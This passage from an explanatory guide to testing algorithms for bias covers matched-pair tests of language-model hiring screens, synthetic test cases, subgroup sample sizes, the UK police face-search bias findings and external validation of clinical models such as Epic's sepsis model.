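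Test cases can also leak into language models' training data, because companies train the models on much of the public internet, which may include published cases. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used 50 published cases written by clinicians and six new cases that were unpublished when they queried the models, so no model could have seen the exact wording of those six. However, a language model helped draft the new cases, and no clinician reviewed them.

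### Rare cases collected on purpose

Ordinary records contain few of the cases where an error does the most damage. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that if people appear in only a few of the images used to test a vision system, mistakes about people barely affect its score. They recommend designing tests for particular corner cases and ranking the failures by severity.

Testers can take some of these cases from the incident reports and complaints they used to list the harms. For the sepsis model, a hospital might search ten years of records for infants with unusual infections. Testers can use these cases to check whether the algorithm recognizes those infections, but not to estimate how often they occur. Mixing the cases into the main test set would also raise the base rate and make the PPV look better than it will be in use, so it is safer to report their results separately. Older cases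 also need to be checked, because the hospital may have changed its equipment or treatment since then.

### Altered cases

Testers can also take a real case, change one detail and run both versions. This avoids much of the trouble with missing outcomes. If changing only the applicant's name changes a loan decision, testers can tell that something is wrong without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid.

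Software engineers had long tested programs this way. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the idea to language systems with a method called CheckList. It combines a list of abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors, with three types of test. Here they are with invented examples for a loan model:

| Type of test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
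| Minimum functionality | Enters simple cases with an obvious answer | A tiny loan to someone with a high income and no debts should be low-risk |
| Invariance | Changes something that should make no difference | Misspelling the street name should leave the score the same |
| Directional expectation | Changes something that should push the score one way | Adding a missed payment should not lower the risk |

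In late 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classified text as positive or negative. Changing a person's name changed the result in 2.4% of Microsoft's tests, 15.1% of Google's and 9.1% of Amazon's. All three services got sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" wrong at least 90% of the time. Those services are now very old, but the method still works for any system that takes an input and returns an answer. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs.

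An algorithm that gives everyone the same score passes every invariance test, so testers also need to measure how well it predicts.

A matched-pair test is an invariance test for a personal attribute such as race or sex, with enough cases to measure the effect. Suppose testers give an algorithm 1,000 pairs of job applications, each pair identical except for the name, which is a man's in version A and a woman's in version B. The algorithm shortlists both versions or neither in 910 pairs, only A in 60, and only B in 30.

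The 910 ties don't help to show which version the algorithm favors. If it favored neither, the other 90 pairs would split like coin tosses, at about 45 each. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more less than 0.2% of the time, so the algorithm very probably favors the men's names. This value doesn't measure the size of the gap in shortlisting rates, which is 3 percentage points in favor of version A. An even split wouldn't prove that names are irrelevant. If 45 pairs favored each version, the statistic would be zero, but the two versions would still have received different answers in 90 pairs.

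### Language models that screen people

Matched pairs work well for testing language models, because a tester can change a few words in an application and keep the rest the same. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models invented applicants for 6,006 real US job postings. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs and answered only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

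GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favored the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, though two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and four showed no clear gap. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for that. Still, the differences among the models are large enough to matter to anyone choosing one.

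An employer that switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have gone from favoring White names by 2.12 points to favoring Black names by 0.61 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, but a provider can change the model behind an online service without changing the service's name. Young and Matthews note that most audits of medical language models used services without a fixed version. Testers should fix the version where the provider allows it, record the version and date, and keep the pairs to rerun after any change.

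The way a tester asks the question can matter as much as the name on the application. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 pairs of first and last names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups. However, candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 places in the rankings, which was about as large as any effect of race or gender, and possibly larger.

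Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether their test could detect bias by planting gaps of known size. It measured a large gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large effects in these five models but weak evidence against small ones, particularly in the lending and triage rankings. When asked an open question about the purpose of an obvious side-by-side comparison, the models said it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. To make the purpose less obvious, the researchers also had them rank candidates whose qualifications differed, with every race appearing equally often at each level of quality.

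Such balancing is easy to get wrong. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for some of the hiring cases, the new wording seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 points behind. But the Black names in that subset were attached to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01, so the two rewordings they tried had no detectable effect. The choice of model or configuration, however, can have a very large effect. Young and Matthews ran 17 models in 24 configurations on the same pain cases, and the share of responses giving the comparison patient (a White man) the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. They found no reliable racial or sex difference across the whole panel, though their first study couldn't rule out gaps in opioid decisions of around 20 percentage points.

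A language model may also answer the same request differently each time. Testers often set its "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word at every step. Gao and colleagues treat the resulting answers as fixed, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that the answers may still vary. Young and Matthews cite one study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between supposedly identical runs, and another in which a clinical system changed its decision in 8.7% of reruns.

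Testers therefore need to run some cases twice without changing anything and count how often the answer differs. In the example with 1,000 job applications, the two versions got different answers in 9% of pairs. If unchanged reruns differed 8.7% of the time, nearly all of those disagreements could be noise. The 60 to 30 split would still be evidence of bias, because random variation should favor each version equally often. Applicants could also complain that their chances depended on when the algorithm was run.

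### What a changed name leaves out

The main objection to these studies is that a name is a poor stand-in for group membership. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, acknowledges that names also suggest social class. A model that marks down a name may be reacting to class, race or both. Using several names for each group helps separate the effect of one unusual name from that of the group, but it doesn't remove the link with class.

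People reveal who they are in other ways too. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signaled that a user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the model's answers. The same type of signal changed answers for Black and White users in almost identical ways (a correlation of 0.98), while different types of signal for the same group produced less similar changes (0.66). When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favorable answers than White users with some signals and less favorable answers with others.

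Explicit labels can also trigger more bias than indirect cues. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when a prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. Results also depend on what the model is asked. According to *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), a test that asks only how employable people with minority names are could find no bias even though the model attaches other stereotypes to them.

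A version of the résumé with no name is a useful addition. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Comparing only the named versions would have missed that penalty.

Matched pairs have a larger gap that even perfect signals wouldn't close. They hold everything else equal, but much of the harm to a group comes from things that aren't equal. The US algorithm that predicted health costs was biased against Black patients, but because it didn't use race, it would have passed a matched-pair test on race with identical results in every pair. Matched pairs can catch a direct reaction to a name or label, but finding harm that comes from other differences takes real cases and separate results for each group.

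### Invented cases

When real cases run out, testers can make some up. Experts may write them by hand, which is slow but lets them describe situations that haven't happened yet. The intended answers need checking. Reviewers of the *AgentFairBench* profiles agreed with the intended label in 92% of lending cases and 88% of hiring cases, but only 67% of triage cases. The clinician who reviewed the triage profiles rejected three labels because triage staff rank patients by priority and don't turn anyone away, so the test required a decision they don't make.

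Software can produce invented cases in much larger numbers. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called 3S for groups with few real test cases. Testers train a generative model on the real test set, use it to produce many new cases from the small group, and run the algorithm on those. Repeating this with several separately trained generators gives a rough idea of how uncertain the results are. For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, 3S's performance estimates had an average error of 11.9, compared with 20.3 for the real test set alone.

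Made-up cases can be more accurate than the real ones they come from, even though the generator has no extra information about the small group. It fills the gap with patterns from the whole dataset, which works as long as the small group follows them. If the group is different, the made-up cases can hide what the testers wanted to find. Van Breugel and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real cases to start from.

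Later evaluations are mixed. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared a synthetic test set and a small real one against a large real one of 71,037 image slices. For female patients under 20, the F1 score (which combines the detection rate and PPV) was off by 0.002 on the synthetic set and by 0.114 on the small real set. The synthetic images were most useful where real ones were scarcest. With health records, however, *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) found that its best generator reproduced most subgroups less faithfully than the whole population. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) adds that a faithful generator reproduces any bias in its source, and that ordinary confidence intervals calculated from synthetic data can be badly wrong because they don't account for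 the generator's errors.

People invented by a language model may also be too alike. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated survey respondents often match the human average but vary too little, with too few extreme answers. The evidence concerns opinions, not benefit claims or medical records, but if invented test cases have the same fault, as they may well, they will include too few of the unusual people a tester most needs. The coverage table should therefore count real and invented cases in separate columns, so that readers can see when a group's detection rate is based on, say, four real overpayments and 1,000 invented ones.

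## Testing each group of people separately

With a varied test set, testers can calculate the detection rate, false positive rate and other measures for each group of people, using the same arithmetic as for the whole population. But the samples get small very quickly as testers divide the test set into groups, and testers often don't know who belongs to which group.

### Choosing the groups

Most teams start with characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as sex, race, age and disability. They should be able to identify others from the list of harms. For example, an algorithm that picks housing-benefit claims to investigate may put people in temporary housing at particular risk, because they move often and their records may not match.

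It also matters to test combinations of traits, such as sex and skin tone. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Those products are long out of date, but Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits the study with prompting NIST to start measuring demographic differences in face recognition in 2019. New York City's hiring audits also have to compare combinations of sex and race.

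Nobody can test every combination of characteristics properly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability already make 80 groups, most of them tiny. It makes sense to choose a few in advance, based on who would suffer most from an error, and to treat anything found in the other groups as something to investigate further.

### Finding out who belongs to a group

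Testers can check an algorithm for racial gaps even if the model doesn't use race, but they need data on people's race. The best source is usually the people themselves. A benefits agency can ask a sample of claimants for their ethnicity, explain that it will use the answers only for testing, and store them where neither the model nor the caseworkers can access them. Some people won't answer, and those who distrust the agency are probably the least likely to. The agency can at least compare the algorithm's scores for people who answered and people who didn't.

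If nobody asked people which group they belong to, testers have to infer it, as Elzayn and colleagues did for US taxpayers. A common American method uses a person's surname and the racial makeup of their neighborhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an algorithm detects 90% of true cases in group A and 70% in group B. Of the true cases that testers label B, a quarter are really A, and of those they label A, 5% are really B. Then the measured rates are:

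- Labeled A: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%
- Labeled B: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 90% = 75%

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14. If the testers know how often the labels are wrong, they can solve these two equations for the true rates.

This works only if mislabeled people resemble the rest of their real group, and they may not. A method that infers ethnicity from neighborhoods is best at recognizing members of group B who live in segregated areas. If the algorithm detects 60% of group B's cases in those areas and 80% elsewhere, testers who recognize only the people in segregated areas will report 60% for the whole group and exaggerate the gap between groups. Asking even a few hundred people their ethnicity would help testers see how often the labels are wrong and for whom.

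### How many people a test needs

In the invented coverage table for housing benefit, the test set had only four overpayments among people in temporary housing. If the algorithm caught three of them, its detection rate would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 95%, too wide to tell whether the algorithm is very good or terrible at detecting overpayments in this group.

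Testers can work out beforehand how many cases they need. Take a system that warns hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating, like Robot Laura in Brazil, which Eticas has audited. Suppose, as a made-up example, that such a system detects about 80% of deteriorating patients, and the hospital wants to know the rate for one ethnic group to within 5 percentage points. The usual formula gives:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

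The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The 246 are patients in that group who really deteriorate, because the detection rate ignores everyone else. If 3% of patients deteriorate, the hospital needs 246 / 0.03 = 8,200 patients from the group. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, it needs the records of 164,000 people. The margin of error makes a big difference:

| Margin of error | True cases needed in the group | People needed in the group (3% base rate) | People needed overall (group is 5%) |
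|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | about 2,100 | about 41,000 |
| 5 points | 246 | 8,200 | 164,000 |
| 3 points | 683 | about 22,800 | about 455,000 |

Comparing two groups takes even more cases. Testers need about 1,090 true cases in each group to have an 80% chance of noticing a difference between detection rates of 80% and 75%.

A single hospital will rarely have 164,000 suitable records, but it can pool records with other hospitals or go back several years. To measure only the detection rate, it can skip the random sample and pull the file of every patient in the group who deteriorated; 246 files are enough. Those files alone can't be used to calculate the PPV, which also depends on the patients who didn't deteriorate. False positive rates are much easier to measure because most people don't have the outcome. If the rate is around 10%, about 860 people without the outcome are enough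 to measure it to within 2 percentage points.

When a group still has too few people for a precise estimate, an honest report gives a wide uncertainty interval. A finding of "no significant difference" can easily mean that the test was too small to detect one.

### Running many comparisons

A gap can also appear by chance. To check for this, testers usually calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large if the groups were really alike. They call the gap statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, so when there is no real difference, one test in 20 gives a false positive.

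Testing ten groups on four measures takes 40 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Real tests overlap, since one person may be a woman, Black and over 60, so the actual chance will be different, but the average number of false alarms is still two.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a gap counts only if its p-value is below 0.125%. This keeps false alarms rare but makes real gaps harder to find, which is a poor choice if missing one means the algorithm goes on harming people. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It allows a few false alarms but limits their expected share among the gaps that testers report. If fresh data are available, it is even better to treat every gap found in the first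 round as unconfirmed and test only those gaps again on new cases.

### Searching for groups nobody named

The worst results may be in a group that no one thought to list. Software can look for such groups by searching combinations of recorded attributes. One easy way is to mark each test case as right or wrong and train a small decision tree to predict the wrong ones. The tree might show that errors are concentrated among claimants under 25 who changed address twice in a year. *Slice Finder* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) is a more careful version. It looks for large groups that can be described with a few conditions and for which the algorithm performs clearly worse than for everyone else, and it corrects for the number of statistical tests.

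That correction is essential. With 20 attributes of five values each, testers can define 147,350 groups using up to three conditions. Testing them all at the 5% level would produce more than 7,000 false alarms, even if the algorithm worked equally well for everyone. Testers can guard against this by searching one half of the data and checking any flagged groups on the other half.

Because images have no columns to sort by, the software has to group similar-looking ones and check where the errors cluster. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested their method, *Domino*, on 1,235 failing groups known in advance, and it identified 36% of them, more than prior methods had. Adding these searches to a list of named groups takes little effort, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no other group is failing.

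### Why equal performance can mislead

Even when a test has enough cases and finds a real gap between groups, the gap does not necessarily mean that the algorithm is unfair, and closing it would not necessarily make the algorithm fair, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025). They show that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness if the groups differ in ways that affect the outcome, even when the data represent each group properly.

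In an invented example, an algorithm sorts patients into two levels of risk, 5% and 40%, and both figures are exactly right for each group of people. The hospital treats only the patients at the 40% level.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 5% risk (not flagged) | 800 | 500 |
| People at 40% risk (flagged) | 200 | 500 |
| People with the outcome | 120 | 225 |
| Detection rate | 80 / 120 = 67% | 200 / 225 = 89% |
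| False positive rate | 120 / 880 = 14% | 300 / 775 = 39% |
| PPV | 40% | 40% |

The algorithm gives two people with the same risk the same treatment, whichever group they belong to, even though it appears to miss far more sick people in group A and to select far more healthy people for treatment in group B. Raising A's detection rate to 89% would require the hospital to treat about 530 more people from that group, each with a risk of only 5%. Equalizing one measure in this way can also unbalance another, and testing cannot remove that conflict.

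Pfohl and colleagues suggest, among other checks, reweighting the data so that the groups have a similar makeup. If testers give A's high-risk patients enough weight to make up half the group, as they do in B, A's detection rate also becomes 89%. The gap therefore came from the mix of patients, not from the algorithm treating similar people differently. The reasons so many people in B are at high risk may still be unjust, but adjusting the threshold wouldn't change them.

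The opposite mistake, missing a real difference between groups, is probably more dangerous. Suppose each of two groups of claimants contains 100 frauds. Investigators find all 100 in group A, but only 50 in group B, the ones that look like past cases. The algorithm flags 80 of the recorded frauds in A, 40 of the recorded frauds in B, and none of the 50 that investigators missed. The detection rate calculated from the records is 80% in both groups, but the true rate in B is 40%. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when the data come from a biased selection, neither separate results for each group nor their own statistical alternatives can be trusted without explicit assumptions about how the selection happened.

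Testers have reason to find out what caused a gap between groups or, if the results are equal, to ask where the recorded outcomes came from.

### The UK police's face-search algorithm

The UK has published an unusually detailed test of this kind, for the software that police use to identify people in images from CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. An officer submits a picture, called the probe. The software compares it with about 19 million custody photos on the Police National Database and returns the most similar ones. A threshold can exclude photos whose similarity score is too low. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the test that forces run around 25,000 such searches a month.

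In the test described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity and gender. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The database contained another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches. In another 3,914 it didn't, so any result above the threshold was a false positive.

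| Threshold | Correct photo returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

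The figures reported in the news, from 0.04% for White subjects to 9.9% for Black women, were measured at a threshold of 0.80. With no threshold, the correct photo came first in 99.91% of searches, with almost no difference between groups. Someone who checked only whether the software found the right person would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly for every group.

Setting the threshold at 0.90 eliminated the false positives but created a different gap between groups. The software returned the correct photo for 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of White and 86.9% of Black subjects.

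The test also shows why it matters to measure combinations of race and gender. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black subjects overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, 5.3% against 3.0% for women, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### How firm the figures are

The test included only 60 Black women, each of whom appeared in about ten searches. Searches using pictures of the same face are not independent, so the standard error of the 9.9% rate is larger than the number of searches suggests. The laboratory reports 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 if the searches were independent. This gives an interval of roughly 5% to 15%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for White women, so the small sample does not explain the gap.

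The size of the gap as a ratio is much less certain. The widely repeated claim that Black women were almost 100 times as likely to produce a false positive is based on a rate of 0.1% for White women. The standard error of that rate was also 0.1%, as would be expected if all the false positives came from a single woman. One more or one fewer such woman would have changed the ratio enormously. Ratios like this need careful interpretation when the smaller rate is close to zero. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's article, repeats a ratio of 358 between West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 for one leading system. The difference in percentage points is usually a safer guide to how many people an algorithm will affect.

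The laboratory decided that corrections for multiple comparisons were "not needed". It reported 17 p-values for differences between groups, so a Bonferroni correction would have required each to be below about 0.003. The main finding, the racial gaps in false positives, easily meets that threshold, as does the gap between Black women and Black men. The overall gap between women and men (p = 0.025) and the gap between White and Black subjects in how often the software found the correct photo (p = 0.033) do not, so these two lesser findings are less certain than they appear.

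A bigger weakness is that the National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which makes it easier to pass with fewer volunteers. At 0.85, for example, the differences were not significant, although the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White subjects. At 0.90, there were no false positives from 60 women, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap between groups in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the gap to fall within that limit.

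The test photos were also mostly clear, and blurred CCTV images may need a different threshold. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test one, so each search is more likely to turn up a lookalike. The percentages are good evidence that the software treats groups differently, but they don't measure how often it makes mistakes in police work.

### Who gets wrongly suggested

A false positive in a face search affects the wrongly matched person, whose custody photo is in the database and who may now become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe. The two people usually belong to the same group, so the outcome depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software.

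The laboratory estimated the combined effect by supposing that the people in the probes had the same ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales in the early 2020s. These are the results at a threshold of 0.70, with the shares of arrests worked out from the counts it lists:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
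| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women make up about 1% of arrests but nearly 10% of the people the software would wrongly put at the top of the list. White men, who account for most arrests, are still the largest group wrongly put there. The laboratory notes that the choice of probes can matter more than the bias in the algorithm. An agency that looked only at the software's error rates would miss the effect of that choice.

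### What the police did with the results

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing the council's documents, that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

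That was a large loss for investigators, but the 56% counts every search that returned someone, whether or not it was the right person, so the drop doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. The loss may well be larger with poor CCTV images. The police could have found out by rerunning pictures from solved cases at both thresholds and counting, for each ethnic group, how often the results included the culprit and how often they included only innocent people.

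The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using after that. According to the Home Office summary, the software returns the correct match in "over 99%" of searches at the police's operational setting. In the laboratory's results, it reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the two figures are comparable, the police are using a threshold at which the gaps between groups are large. In the same summary, the Home Office describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

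Ministers first heard about the problem in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Home Office published the report that December. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" not to have been told earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

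The Home Office's main defense is that people check the results. A trained operator looks at the photos, an investigating officer reviews any match, and the police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although no one knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

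Human review could reduce the harm, but the laboratory left it out of the evaluation. Review is also hardest where the algorithm fails, because the wrong photos that reach the operator are the ones that look most like the probe. Testers could measure this fairly simply by giving operators a mixture of correct and incorrect matches from every group, without telling them which are which, and counting how many incorrect matches they accept.

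The police inspectorate's November 2026 report on how the checks work in practice found that some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and that some acted on matches without enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. Officers had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. CaraComp reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match.

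The government had asked the inspectors to look at whether the bias had affected anyone, which is difficult to establish after the fact. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that police don't log their use of the searches, so people could become suspects without ever learning why.

The police were using a version from 2020, and its maker has updated the product several times since. The Home Office has instead bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes settings at which the new algorithm is highly accurate with "no significant demographic variation in performance". That is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as the laboratory's definition of fairness, and the benefit depends on the police keeping to those settings. The Home Office planned to start trying out the new algorithm in early 2026.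 In November 2026 the inspectors still reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The government had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog a week before their report, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

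## Testing in new places, periods and populations

An algorithm that works well for every group in one hospital's records may still fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital five years later. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the algorithm and the data it is later used on. Testers can look for this before release by running the algorithm on records from other places and later periods, which is called external validation.

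### Three kinds of shift

| What changes | What stays the same | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, such as patients' ages | The risk for a person with given inputs | Compare the inputs in the old and new data, then reweight one set to match the other and see whether the gap in performance closes |
| The base rate | How people with the outcome look in the data, and how people without it look | Compare the average predicted risk with the share of people who have the outcome, and check that the detection rate and specificity haven't moved |
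| The relation between inputs and outcome, beyond what a new base rate explains | Sometimes nothing | Compare outcomes in the old and new data for people with the same inputs |

The mix of patients varies even among hospitals that treat the same disease. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an ovarian-tumor study in which the average age of patients at the nine largest centers ranged from 43 to 56. A new mix can lower the AUROC even if every predicted risk is still correct, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. The paper also cites a study of 104 heart disease models, whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on data from elsewhere. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss arose because the new patients were more alike.

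Base rates vary too. In the ovarian study, 26% of patients at cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at other hospitals. Suppose a model gives correct risks at the cancer centers, and malignant and benign tumors look the same everywhere. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% has odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. At the other hospitals, these odds need to be multiplied by the ratio of the two base-rate odds:

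0.67 × (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.26 / 0.74) = 0.21

Odds of 0.21 mean a risk of about 17%, so a surgeon at one of those hospitals who believed the 40% figure would overtreat. This kind of shift is fairly easy to repair, because one correction to the odds fixes every prediction, and it may also be common. In data on patients hospitalized with heart failure, *Validation of prediction models* found that baseline risk varied substantially between centers and periods, while the effects of the predictors hardly varied.

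A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is harder to fix. At the start of the 2000s, EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death after heart surgery, predicted that 5.6% of patients in Great Britain and Ireland would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Patients had become older, which raised the predictions, while better care had probably made surgery safer for patients with the same inputs. The AUROC showed no steady decline over those years, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

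The relation can also change when people record an input differently. In another ovarian study, the share of patients whom clinicians recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from roughly 0% to 20%, partly because some clinicians asked more thoroughly. Van Calster and colleagues point out that more careful measurements can even make a model perform worse, because its developers fitted it to less careful ones.

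### How to run an external validation

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, divide external validation into five steps:

1. Get suitable data. They should cover the people the model is meant for. UK Biobank, a large research database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so it can't show how a model works for younger adults. The inputs also have to be ones that staff would have at the moment of prediction.
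2. Run the model unchanged. If the testers refit it to the new data first, they are testing a different model.
3. Compare the predictions with what happened, using the AUROC and a calibration plot, for everyone and for important groups.
4. Check whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm, for example with net benefit.
5. Report the results in full, including how the new data differ from the old.

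The calibration plot in the third step can reveal errors that cancel out in the total. Riley and colleagues used data from 2,188 patients in the western US to build a model that predicts death after a heart attack, then tested it on 38,642 others from the same study. Total deaths were within about 1% of the prediction, and the AUROC was 0.81. But patients with predicted risks above 20% died less often than the model predicted. A doctor who reserved a risky treatment for those patients would have given it to some who didn't need it.

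Testers also have to decide which places and periods to hold back. Suppose a developer has records from five hospitals for 2019 to 2025. Holding back a random fifth of the patients shows only how well the model works on patients from the same hospitals and years. Holding back all of 2025 tests it on a new period, and holding back one hospital tests it in a new place. Better still, the developer can build the model on four hospitals, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each hospital has been held back once. The developer can then build the final model on all the data.

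The spread of those five results matters more than their average. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting hospital deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but in a new group the AUROC could be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths between about a quarter of the number predicted and nearly twice that number. A single test could therefore have made the model look good or poor.

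Testing an algorithm on later patients at the same hospital is usually the easiest test to arrange. It is also the least demanding, because the equipment, habits and local population are mostly the same. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review of 40 studies, found seven with any external validation. Five of those used later patients from the same institution, and only two used another hospital or region.

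### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure in external validation involved a model for warning staff of sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals were already using. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

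Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reported an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

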